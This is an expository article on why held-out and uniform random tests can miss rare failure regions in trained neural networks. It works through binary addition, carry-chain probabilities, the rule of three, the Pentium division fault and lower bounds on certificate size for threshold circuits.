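# Rare errors that uniform random testing misses in trained neural networks

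## What a held-out test measures, and why addition is a good test case

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs match a set of worked examples. Developers then usually run the network on examples not used in training and count the mistakes. The count is a good guide to how often the network will be wrong on inputs of the same kind. A good score can mislead people who also take it as a guide to whether the network has learned the task correctly, because a network can get every example in a large random test right and still be wrong on a small part of the inputs it accepts.

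Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) found such a case in binary addition, in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to accept or reject a proposed sum of two numbers. One network for 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255) made no mistakes on two fixed sets of examples, 200,000 from its training data and 32,770 that the training had not used. On another 163,840 examples it made two mistakes, an accuracy of about 99.9988 per cent. The network has therefore not learned addition, because a correct procedure for addition makes no mistakes.

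### What the score estimates

The *input space* of a network is the set of all inputs it can receive. For the 8-bit checker, this is every combination of two 8-bit numbers and a 9-bit proposed sum, or 2^25 (about 33.6 million) inputs. The *failure region*, or error set, is the set of inputs on which a given network is wrong. These inputs need not be close together. The *error rate* is the probability that the network is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution, which is a rule that gives each input its chance of being drawn. The distribution must be stated because the same network can have one error rate on random sums and a different one on the sums in a shop's accounts.

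Developers commonly divide their labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers, into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the parameters, and the *validation set* to choose between versions of the network or decide when to stop training. They use the *held-out test set* only to estimate the error rate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis split the 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit numbers into 45,875 for training, 3,277 for validation and 16,384 for testing. Each pair supplied ten examples, one with the correct sum and one with each of the nine wrong sums that differ from it in a single bit.

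*Uniform random testing* means drawing test inputs so that every member of a stated pool is equally likely. The choice of pool matters because sampling never reaches inputs outside it. A pool with ten examples for each of 65,536 pairs contains 655,360 inputs, about 2 per cent of the checker's input space. The other 98 per cent consists of proposed sums with two or more wrong bits.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out the step from a score to an error rate. For a network $f$ and test examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, the score is the *empirical error*. If each wrong answer counts 1 and each right answer 0, it is

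$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

A held-out test score estimates a network's *expected error*, $R(f)=\Pr[f(X)\neq Y]$, the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same distribution. The estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the network, the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning therefore treats scoring a finished network as simply estimating a mean. Error on the training examples is generally a biased estimate because the network depends on them.

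The 232,770 correct answers in the opening case are weaker evidence than they look because they don't meet the condition of independence. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ran both checks every 500 training steps and accepted a network only at a point where it made no mistakes on either. Every accepted network therefore had a perfect score on both checks, whatever its error rate on other inputs. Only the held-out examples, which played no part in the selection, give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

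And what they estimate is a size. If $E$ is the failure region and the tester draws uniformly from a pool $Q$, then

$$R(f)=\frac{|E\cap Q|}{|Q|},$$

the share of the pool that the failure region takes up. The share does not fix where the region lies, so two networks can have the same error rate and never be wrong on the same input. Nor does it describe any single input. A network with no randomness in it gives the same answer to the same sum every time, and that answer is either right or wrong. A small share can also go with an enormous count. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a network that fails on one pair in a billion fails on some 3.4 × 10^29 of them.

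*Exact correctness*, which means being right on every input in the input space, needs a different formula. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, replace the average loss by the worst loss on any input. Where each input has one right answer $f^\star(x)$, this becomes

$$L^{*}(f)=\max_{x}\,\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq f^\star(x)],$$

which is 0 if the failure region is empty and 1 if it contains even one input. Suppose that a perfect 8-bit checker acquires a single wrong answer. The worst case jumps from 0 to 1, while the average over the input space moves by one part in 33.6 million. No realistic sample would register the change.

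György and colleagues argue that for deductive tasks, including arithmetic, developers should aim for systems that work even in the worst case, partly because the maker of a general-purpose system cannot know what distribution of inputs its users will supply. They grant that this goal is out of reach where data alone define the right answer, as in image recognition. Many uses also don't require it, since good average performance may be enough when a rare mistake does little harm. But measuring average performance does not justify a claim about the worst case.

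### How a carry travels

Binary notation uses only the digits 0 and 1, called bits. Its positions are numbered from right to left, starting at 0, and are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four bits, 5 + 3 is written as 0101 + 0011. As in school arithmetic, we add each column from right to left, carrying 1 to the next column when the sum is 2 or more.

| Position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
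| First number (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second number (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum (8) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the carry | absorbs it | passes it on | passes it on | creates it |

At position 0 both bits are 1. They add up to two, which is 10 in binary, so the sum bit is 0 and a 1 carries to the left. Position 1 has a 0 and a 1, and with the incoming carry the total is again two, so the sum bit is 0 and another 1 carries. The same happens at position 2. Position 3 has two 0s, so the carry becomes the sum bit there and goes no further. The result is 1000, or 8.

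The two bits at a position settle what it does. If both are 1, it creates a carry, whatever arrives from the right. If exactly one of them is 1, it passes on an incoming carry and otherwise sends nothing. If both are 0, it absorbs any carry that arrives. Kedem and Muntimadugu (2016), in *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders*, give the rule as a pair of formulas. With $a_k$ and $b_k$ for the two bits at position $k$, $c_k$ for the incoming carry and $s_k$ for the sum bit,

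$$s_k=a_k\oplus b_k\oplus c_k,\qquad c_{k+1}=a_kb_k\lor a_kc_k\lor b_kc_k,\qquad c_0=0.$$

The first formula sets $s_k$ to 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The second produces a carry to the left when at least two of them are 1.

A *carry chain* is a carry that arises at one position and travels through the positions directly above it. Its length is the number of positions that produce the carry or pass it on, so the chain in 5 + 3 has length 3. The longest possible chain when adding two *n*-bit numbers has length *n*. For example, the 8-bit sum 255 + 1 has a chain of length 8.

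Chains can also occur end to end. Kedem and Muntimadugu work through the example 86 + 59, whose bits are 01010110 and 00111011. A carry arises at position 1 and travels through positions 2 and 3. At position 4 both bits are 1, so the old carry affects only that column's sum bit, and a new carry arises and travels through positions 5 and 6. Six columns in a row send out a carry, but neither chain is longer than 3. Published studies use both counts of consecutive carries and measures of chain length, which will rank this sum differently.

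Long chains are hard because a bit of the answer can depend on input bits many positions to its right. In the 4-bit example, changing the 3 to a 2 makes the sum 0101 + 0010. Only the rightmost bit of the second number is different, but all four bits of the answer change, from 1000 to 0111. To get the leftmost bit right, a network must bring information from the far right across every position in between. A shortcut that uses only a few neighbouring positions will fail on a long chain, but it succeeds on most random sums because long chains are rare among them.

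### Producing a sum and recognising one

Researchers use "addition" to mean two different tasks for networks. In the more familiar one, the network receives two numbers and produces their sum. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained a design called the Neural GPU to do this and counted an answer as wrong if even one digit of a 100-digit number was wrong. The network in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) closely follows the method for adding by hand. It alternates between adding the bits at each position and moving the carries one place to the left, and it reaches the answer in at most 2*n* steps for *n*-bit numbers.

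The other task is to check a proposed sum. An *addition recogniser*, such as the 8-bit checker in the opening case, receives two numbers *a* and *b* and a proposed sum *z*, and should accept exactly when *z* = *a* + *b*. It can err by accepting a false sum or by rejecting a true one.

A network that produces 8-bit sums has 65,536 possible inputs, while the recogniser has 33.6 million. Only one of the 512 possible proposals for each pair of numbers is right, so a recogniser that rejects everything would score 99.8 per cent on uniformly random inputs. It would still score 90 per cent on the pool of correct sums and one-bit errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis used near misses in their pool to avoid wrong sums far from the right one. In their checks during training, they scored true and false sums separately, which immediately exposes a recogniser that rejects everything.

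### Why addition suits the question

For most neural network tasks, nobody can list the failure region because nobody has the right answer for every input, but a computer can add any two numbers. Price and colleagues point out that a simple algorithm has a well-defined output for every conceivable input, so stopping at a low error rate on one distribution is unsatisfying. For short numbers, we can test every input. There are about 16.8 million pairs of 12-bit numbers, few enough to run a small network on all of them.

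We also know that a network can do the task perfectly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) presents a small network that takes in two binary numbers one position at a time and keeps the carry in memory. It was trained on all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, and the paper proves from the network's weights that it outputs the right sum for every pair of integers. The best standard recurrent network trained for comparison scored at most 79.4 per cent on the test sets. Rare mistakes in addition therefore can't be explained by the task being impossible for a network. The proof was needed to show that the network is correct for all integers, because its 100 per cent test score could not have established that.

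Finally, the difficulty of addition has a known structure. Kedem and Muntimadugu studied circuits that may lose a carry but never produce a spurious one. Under mild further assumptions, the errors of such a circuit depend only on which carry chains occur. There are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible chains for *n*-bit numbers, or 2,080 for 64-bit numbers, and from these one can compute the exact average error over all 3.4 × 10^38 pairs.

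A trained network need not err in the same orderly way, but there is evidence that carries affect its errors. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all failures on 20-digit decimal sums occurred when there were at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. Additional carries made no difference. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes a risk that grows more steadily with the number of carries. It treats errors at one class of carries as independent, so a model that errs with probability *p* at each such carry handles *k* of them correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. This often matches the observed mistakes. The two papers study different networks and use different measures, so their results need not conflict. They suggest looking for errors first in sums with long carries, without assuming that all errors occur there.

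### Three situations that look alike

A report that a network "fails on unusual sums" can mean that it has a rare failure region inside the tested distribution, that the distribution changed, or that the inputs were longer than any in training. The 8-bit recogniser is a clear case of the first. Its two mistakes were on examples drawn from the same pool as the training examples, generated in the same way and of the same length. They were two of 163,840 examples, and a smaller test would probably have missed them.

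The distribution changes when the inputs in use differ in frequency or form from those in the test. György and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others in which Transformers answered perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but dropped to chance level on a different distribution. The change need not introduce new inputs. If somebody used the 8-bit recogniser mainly on the two examples it gets wrong, its error rate would be close to 100 per cent, though the network and its failure region would be unchanged. More generally, György and colleagues note that the worst error rate over all possible distributions equals the worst error on any one input, so only a network with an empty failure region is safe against every change of distribution.

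Longer inputs enlarge the input space. Price and colleagues trained networks on 20-digit numbers and tested them on much longer ones, where they got over 99 per cent of uniformly random cases right. The same networks usually handled a carry of 20 steps and failed at 30. A carry of 30 steps cannot occur when adding 20-digit numbers, so no training example could have contained one. Such carries do occur with longer numbers, but so rarely that the random test missed them. This case combines two of the situations, which is one reason readers of this literature confuse them.

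*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trains small language-model-style networks on two-digit decimal sums, then changes one thing at a time to separate layout errors from carrying errors. One set of tests keeps the old values and only pads them to three digits, as in 049 + 007. Others use genuine three-digit numbers with no carry into the hundreds (241 + 320), with a carry into the hundreds (289 + 173), or with a carry into a new thousands digit (782 + 289). A network that fails on 049 + 007 has a problem with the layout, but it may still carry correctly.

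This distinction determines whether more testing of the same kind would help. A larger random sample from the old pool may eventually hit a rare failure region inside it, but no sample from that pool can include a layout or length that the pool lacks.

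## How likely a random sample is to miss a failure region

A random test misses a failure region when every one of its examples falls outside the region. Suppose the region takes up a share $e$ of the pool. A single draw misses it with probability $1-e$. If the tester draws each example independently, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all $m$ examples miss is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-e)^m\approx\exp(-em).$$

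The approximation is good whenever $e$ is small. The product $em$ is the average number of failing inputs in a sample of $m$ inputs. If a network fails on one input in a thousand, a sample of a thousand inputs contains one failing input on average, but 37 per cent of such samples contain none.

Independent draws can pick the same input twice. A tester with a finite pool can avoid this by sampling without replacement, which means setting each input aside once it has been used. Every clean draw then removes a harmless input, so the failing ones make up a growing share of those that remain. For a pool of $N$ inputs of which $K$ fail, the chance of missing all of them is

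$$P(\text{miss})=\binom{N-K}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}=\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{K}{N-i}\right).$$

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use this formula to calculate how likely each of their faulty networks is to pass a random test. Their 8-bit recogniser failed on two of 163,840 held-out examples. A random sample of 10,000 of those examples has an 88 per cent chance of missing both failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the tester needs a sample of about 127,000, or 78 per cent of the examples. With independent draws, the tester would need about 245,000, which is more than the number of held-out examples.

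If only one input fails, the formula reduces to $1-m/N$, so a tester must run 95 per cent of the pool to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling without replacement helps only when the sample is a sizeable part of the pool. No tester can run a sizeable part of all pairs of 64-bit numbers, so the two formulas give practically the same answer for that pool.

### The rule of three

In practice nobody knows $e$. The tester has run $m$ tests, the network has passed them all, and the question is how large its error rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have had a chance of exactly 5 per cent. Setting $(1-e)^m=0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

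$$m\ln(1-e)=\ln 0.05\approx-2.996,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\approx\frac{3}{m},$$

because $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$ when $e$ is small. This is the *rule of three*. A million clean tests put the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate at about 3 in a million.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983) discussed the problem for medical readers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the rule for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or even a complication. After 100 operations without a complication, the bound on the complication rate is still 3 per cent. They recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. The rule errs on the side of caution, giving 10 per cent at 30 cases, where the exact bound is 9.5 per cent, and 30 per cent at 10 cases, where the exact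 bound is 26 per cent.

The same formula tells a tester how many independent tests to run for a good chance of meeting at least one failure.

| Error rate | Tests for a 50% chance | Tests for a 95% chance | Chance that a million tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,930 | 30,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,300 | 300,000 | 0.005% |
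| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 3 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 3 billion | 99.9% |

Finding a failure takes ten times as many random tests each time the error rate falls tenfold. A million tests will almost certainly catch a failure that occurs on 1 in 100,000 inputs and almost certainly miss one that occurs on 1 in 100 million. These odds do not depend on the size of the input space, which is why random testing works well for estimating an error rate but badly for showing that there are no errors.

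The 95 per cent means that if the true error rate is above $3/m$, the method gives a clean result less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that a particular network's error rate is below $3/m$. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible the various error rates were before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors chosen to express ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates. After 1,000 clean tests, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives an average error rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1 in 2,000.

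According to the same paper, a 95 per cent bound chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that combining several such bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the stated confidence level implies. Suppose a program relies on two networks, with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and each passes $m$ tests of its own. Adding their separate 95 per cent bounds of $3/m$ gives $6/m$. But the chance that both networks pass all their tests is about $\exp(-m(e_1+e_2))$, so $3/m$ is already a 95 per cent bound on the sum of the two rates, and $6/m$ is a 99.75 per cent bound. People who treat an upper bound as an estimate of the error rate will usually be too pessimistic.

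### How rare long carry chains are

For addition, we can calculate how much of the pool a particular kind of failure would take up. Suppose a network's failure region is exactly the set of sums with a carry chain of length $k$ or more.

Draw two *n*-bit numbers uniformly at random, so that every bit is an independent toss of a fair coin. A position then creates a carry (two 1s) with probability 1/4 and passes one on (a 1 and a 0) with probability 1/2. For a chain to cover a given stretch of $k$ positions, the lowest must create a carry and the other $k-1$ must pass it on. As Izsak (2007), in *Special Cases of Carry Propagation*, notes, the probability of this is

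$$\frac14\times\left(\frac12\right)^{k-1}=\frac{1}{2^{k+1}}.$$

A chain of length $k$ or more can start at any of the lowest $n-k+1$ positions. Averages add up even when the events are not independent, so the expected number of such chains in a random sum is

$$\frac{n-k+1}{2^{k+1}}.$$

Random testing easily finds full-length carry chains in short numbers. A carry chain through all eight positions of an 8-bit sum occurs in 128 of the 65,536 possible pairs, a probability of 1/512, so a random sample of 10,000 pairs will contain about 20 of them. A chain through all 64 positions of a 64-bit sum has probability 1/2^65. Someone testing a billion random sums every second would wait about 1,170 years on average for the first one.

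For 100-bit numbers, the figures are as follows.

| Chain length at least | Expected number per random sum | Chance that a million sums contain one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 in 100 | practically 100% |
| 20 | 3.9 in 100,000 | practically 100% |
| 25 | 1.1 in a million | 68% |
| 30 | 3.3 in 100 million | 3% |
| 40 | 2.8 in 100 billion | 0.003% |

For $k=30$ the probability is $71/2^{31}$, or about 3.3 in 100 million. A network that gets all such sums wrong, and no others, therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of a perfect score on a million random tests.

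Strictly speaking, the expected number of chains is slightly larger than the probability that a sum has at least one, since a sum can contain several. Izsak sets out an exact formula, using methods from an earlier article by Pippenger (2002), *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition*. Two chains cannot overlap, because the lowest position of the upper chain would have to create a carry and pass one on at the same time, and chains in separate stretches are independent. Counting the ways to place $j$ separate chains then gives

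$$P(\text{some chain}\ge k)=\sum_{j\ge1}(-1)^{j-1}\binom{n-j(k-1)}{j}\frac{1}{2^{j(k+1)}}.$$

The first term is the expected number from before. For 100 bits and $k=30$, the second term is about 2 in 10^16, so we can ignore it.

Price and colleagues put the chance that a bit is carried $k$ times at $2^{-k}$ and conclude that random examples will not reveal a failure to carry more than about 20 bits. The exact threshold depends on the length of the numbers and the size of the test. A million random 100-bit sums contain about 39 chains of length 20 or more, so a test of that size would reveal a network that always failed on them. Chains of length 30 or more are over a thousand times rarer, and no ordinary increase in the size of the test would compensate for that.

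### The longest chain in a typical sum

Computer designers studied these carry chains long before anyone trained a network to add, because waiting for carries slows an adder down. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946), in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, planned a machine for numbers of 39 binary digits and a sign. One of their designs moves all outstanding carries one place to the left, checks whether new ones have arisen, and repeats until there are none. They calculated that this takes five rounds on average, although a carry can travel through all 39 positions.

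Their analysis gives an upper bound of log₂ *n* on the average length of the longest chain. Knuth proved a sharper formula in 1978, and Pippenger later derived it by elementary methods. Grübel and Reimers (2001) quote Knuth's formula in *On the Number of Iterations Required by von Neumann Addition*. For binary numbers, the average is about log₂ *n* − 0.67, with a tiny fluctuation and an error that vanishes as *n* grows. This is about 6 for 100-bit numbers, and doubling the length of the numbers adds only one position.

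Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues explain the logarithm with a short argument in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*. Wherever a chain passes a carry on, one number has a 0 and the other has a 1. The second number and the chain's location therefore determine the first number's bits along the chain. Stating the location takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the chain is *i* positions longer than log₂ *n*, the first number can be described in about *i* fewer bits than its own length. There are few descriptions that short, so at most a fraction of about 2^−*i* of all numbers can have one.

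Pippenger shows that the variance of the longest chain's length remains bounded however long the numbers become, so the length also stays close to its average. Only about 1 in 90 random 100-bit sums has a chain of length 12 or more. Short chains help an adder run quickly, but a random test consists almost entirely of them and so rarely checks the long ones.

Long runs of consecutive carries are much more common than long chains. A position that receives a carry sends one out with probability 3/4, because it can either pass on the old carry or create a new one. Each extra position therefore makes a run 3/4 as likely, but a chain only half as likely. About 1 in 460 random 100-bit sums has a run of at least 30 consecutive carries, while about 1 in 30 million has a chain of that length. A tester who selects sums by counting consecutive carries will find many that look hard, but nearly all of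 them consist of several short chains end to end, so no carry has to travel far.

In decimal, long chains are rarer still. Grübel and Reimers treat any base $b$, where a position creates a carry with probability $(b-1)/(2b)$ and passes one on when the two digits add up to $b-1$. For decimal digits, the first probability is 0.45. The second is 1/10, since ten of the hundred pairs of digits add up to 9. The expected number of chains of length at least $k$ in a sum of two *n*-digit numbers is then

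$$(n-k+1)\times\frac{4.5}{10^{k}}.$$

For 100-digit numbers and chains of 10 or more digits, the probability is about 4 in 100 million, close to the figure for 30 binary positions. The longest chain in a random 100-digit sum averages only about 2.4 digits.

### The choice of pool

The error rate in all these formulas depends on the pool of inputs, and for an addition recogniser the choice of pool can determine the test result. If the pool contains every triple of two 12-bit numbers and a proposed 13-bit sum, only one in 2^13, or 8,192, triples has the right sum, so a recogniser that rejects everything is 99.988 per cent accurate.

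Only a true sum would expose the recogniser, and a tester who draws triples uniformly needs about 24,500 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the tester draws from a pool of true sums and one-bit errors instead, 41 examples are enough for the same chance. With 64-bit numbers, only one triple in 2^65 is a true sum, so in practice a uniform test would never check whether the recogniser can accept anything.

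The smaller pool can also miss errors. Suppose another 12-bit recogniser's only mistake is to accept every proposal with exactly two wrong bits. It scores 100 per cent on the pool of true sums and one-bit errors, however many examples the tester draws. There are 78 such proposals for each pair of numbers, so its error rate over all triples is nearly 1 per cent, and 314 uniform triples would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. A tester can guard against both faults by drawing a sample from each pool and reporting the two scores separately. Each bound applies only to the pool that supplied its examples.

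### Dependent examples and repeated tests

The rule of three assumes independent draws, but a recogniser's examples come in groups. For 12-bit numbers, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use 20,000 pairs in each of the two checks that a network must pass during training. Each pair supplies 14 examples, so each check has 280,000. Counting examples would give a bound of 3/280,000, or about 1 in 93,000, while counting pairs would give 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700.

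Which bound is right depends on how the errors cluster. If a faulty network gets only one example wrong in each pair it fails on, the fraction of pairs with an error is 14 times the fraction of examples with an error, and testing all 14 examples for each of 20,000 pairs detects the fault about as well as 280,000 separate draws. If it gets all 14 wrong, testing the other 13 examples doesn't increase the chance of detection, and only the weaker bound holds.

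The networks in these experiments probably fall between these two cases. They compute their own sum without seeing the proposed one, then compare them. A network that gets one bit of its own sum wrong will tend to make two errors on that pair, rejecting the true sum and accepting the near miss that matches its own answer. A tester who doesn't know the error pattern in advance should count pairs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis avoid the problem by drawing individual examples when they later calculate how many tests would expose a faulty network.

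Testing many networks and keeping one that passes also weakens the bound. Suppose that 20 unrelated networks each have an error rate of $3/m$ and a developer tests each on a separate set of $m$ examples. Each network has a 5 per cent chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. The usual bound does not account for these repeated attempts. If the developer tests all 20 on the same examples, their results may be related and the chance may differ from 64 per cent, but the selection still undermines the bound.

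A correction is possible if the test examples had no influence on the networks themselves. For $r$ attempts, the chance that any network with an error rate above $e$ passes is at most $r(1-e)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$e\approx\frac{\ln(20r)}{m}.$$

In Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiments, the learning-rate schedule covers 80,000 training steps, which allows 160 attempts, one every 500 steps. The bound then rises from $3/m$ to about $8/m$, where $m$ is the number of pairs. This correction can apply to their validation check, because training did not use those examples, but not to the check on the training data. It also fails if a developer studies the mistakes on a test and changes the network or its training to remove them, since the next network then depends on the test. The rule of three is valid again for a fresh random sample used once on the finished network.

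### The Pentium division fault

Makers of arithmetic hardware have faced the same difficulty. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, when he found an inconsistency in his results. He traced it to the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor. The unit used a lookup table to choose the digits of a quotient, and five entries in the table were missing. Only divisors with certain bit patterns could lead to the missing entries, so almost every division came out right, but the few that failed did so every time. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, the processor returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

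Intel estimated that about one random division in 9 billion would give an inaccurate result. At that rate, a tester would need about 27 billion independent random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. Intel also calculated that an average spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years.

IBM, which sold computers with the processor, disputed this and put the interval at as little as 24 days. Most of the difference came from IBM's assumption that users carry out far more divisions in a day. But IBM also argued that the numbers in financial spreadsheets, unlike Intel's operands, are not random patterns of bits, and that the error rate on them could be about 1 in 100 million, some 90 times Intel's figure. Both rates could be correct, because they describe the same processor on different distributions of inputs. In December 1994 Intel agreed to replace the processor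 for any owner who asked, and it took a charge of 475 million dollars to cover the cost.

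## Proofs that testing on examples cannot certify a network

Choosing test inputs carefully can work better than sampling them at random. A single well-chosen division, for example, would have exposed the Pentium fault. But to prove that a network's error rate is exactly zero, a tester needs a list of inputs that no faulty network could get entirely right. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that, for threshold circuits and for an idealised Transformer, even the shortest such list can include every possible input.

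### Candidates, survivors and certificates

What a set of examples proves about a network depends on which functions the network might be computing. If it could only be adding or subtracting, the example 5 + 3 = 8 would show that it adds. If it could be computing any function at all, the tester would have to run every input, because some function agrees with addition on every input except the one left out. Any proof therefore starts from a class $\mathcal H$ of candidate functions that includes the network's own, such as all the functions that circuits of a certain size can compute.

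The target $f^\star$ is the function that the network ought to compute. A tester picks a set $S$ of inputs and looks up the right answer to each. The candidates that survive are those that give all of these answers:

$$V(S)=\{h\in\mathcal H : h(x)=f^\star(x)\ \text{for every } x\in S\}.$$

The target always survives. If it is the only candidate that does, $S$ is a *certificate*, so any network in the class that passes it is right on every input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call a wrong candidate that survives a *deceiver*. An example removes a wrong candidate $h$ exactly when it is in $h$'s error set $E_h$, so a certificate must contain at least one input from the error set of every wrong candidate. $\operatorname{cert}(f^\star,\mathcal H)$ denotes the size of the smallest certificate.

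Researchers who study teaching call such a certificate a teaching set, meaning a set of examples from which a pupil could work out which function the teacher has in mind. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) gives a class of functions whose certificates vary widely in size. With 1,000 inputs, the class has 1,001 candidates: one function that rejects everything and, for each input, a function that accepts only that input. Certifying the function that rejects everything takes all 1,000 examples, because if we leave out an input, we can't rule out the function that accepts it. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) points out that each of the other functions needs only one example. Once we know that the right answer on input 17 is "accept", for instance, only one candidate remains.

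### One example removes at most one candidate

The function that rejects everything is hard to certify because its 1,000 rivals err in 1,000 different places. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis turn this into a general principle. Suppose the class contains $K$ wrong candidates, each with at least one error, and no two of their error sets overlap. An input can then lie in at most one of these error sets, so each example removes at most one of the $K$ candidates. After fewer than $K$ examples at least one of them survives. Hence

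$$\operatorname{cert}(f^\star,\mathcal H)\ge K.$$

The argument holds however the tester chooses the examples, even if they choose each one after seeing the network's answers to the earlier ones. A correct network gives only right answers, so a tester who follows a fixed procedure and sees only the answers will always run the same tests on it. If those tests did not form a certificate, some faulty network would pass them too.

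To apply the principle, we need many wrong candidates, no two of which are wrong on the same input. *Trigger blocks* provide them. Let $d$ be the number of input bits, which is $3n+1$ for a recogniser of *n*-bit sums, and choose $t$ of the $d$ bit positions. Each of the $2^t$ possible patterns at those positions defines a block containing all inputs with that pattern, so every input belongs to exactly one block. Suppose that for each block, the class contains a candidate that is right everywhere outside the block and wrong somewhere inside it. Then a certificate needs at least $2^t$ examples.

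### One extra gate in a threshold circuit

A *threshold gate* multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. It is a simple model of a neural network unit. A threshold circuit connects such gates, one of which gives the final output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output.

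Back de Luca and Fountoulakis start from a correct circuit of depth at least 2 and add one gate that recognises a trigger block. The gate gives weight +1 to the positions where the pattern has a 1 and −1 to those where it has a 0. Its threshold is the number of 1s in the pattern. For the pattern 101 in the first three positions, it outputs 1 when

$$x_1-x_2+x_3\ge 2.$$

The pattern itself gives exactly 2, and any deviation loses at least 1, so no other pattern reaches the threshold.

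The output gate of the original circuit accepts when its weighted sum $\sum_j w_jz_j$ reaches some threshold $\theta$. The modified output gate also reads the trigger gate's output $c$, with a weight $M$ larger than everything else combined:

$$\sum_j w_jz_j \pm Mc\ge\theta,\qquad M=\sum_j|w_j|+|\theta|+1.$$

Outside the block, $c$ is 0 and the circuit behaves as before. Inside it, $c$ is 1 and the large term determines the output regardless of the rest of the circuit. The circuit then accepts the whole block if the term has a plus sign and rejects it if the term has a minus sign. At least one of these constant answers is wrong on half the block or more, and the construction uses that one. The circuit gets no deeper, because the trigger gate reads the input directly and feeds straight into the output gate.

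This proves the theorem. If a threshold circuit with $s$ gates can compute a function at a given depth of 2 or more, then certifying that function against all circuits of that depth with up to $s+1$ gates takes at least $2^t$ examples, for every $t$ from 1 to $d$. When $t=d$, each block is a single input and the bound is $2^d, the size of the whole input space. A tester who cannot exclude one extra gate must therefore run every input. Shorter triggers give a weaker bound, but they produce faulty circuits that are wrong on more inputs, which matters once we tolerate some mistakes.

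The number of gates and levels the construction adds depends on how easily a circuit can recognise a pattern. If AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, the construction adds two gates and one level. If each gate can take only two inputs, recognising $t$ bits takes a tree of gates, and the construction adds up to $2t+2$ gates. When there is room for only a few extra two-input gates, the proof gives only a small lower bound.

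### Why some functions have small certificates

Large certificates are not inevitable. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give an explicit exception, the function that accepts a string of $d$ bits if it contains exactly one 1 or consists entirely of 1s. Two threshold gates can compute it and one cannot. To certify it against all circuits with at most two gates, it is enough to test the strings with zero, one, two, $d-1$ or $d$ 1s, which for $d\ge4$ makes

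$$\binom d2+2d+2$$

examples. For 20-bit strings this is 232 out of 1,048,576. Allow a third gate, and by the theorem the same function needs all 1,048,576.

The 232 examples suffice because matching them leaves a two-gate circuit little freedom. In one of the proof's two cases, the answers on strings with at most two 1s force every weight at the output gate to be positive and the other gate to be off for all strings with two or more 1s. Adding a 1 to such a string can therefore only raise the score. The examples include every string with a single 0, and these score below the threshold, so every string with between two and $d-1$ 1s must also score below it. A circuit with a third gate can break this pattern on one string and keep it on the others.

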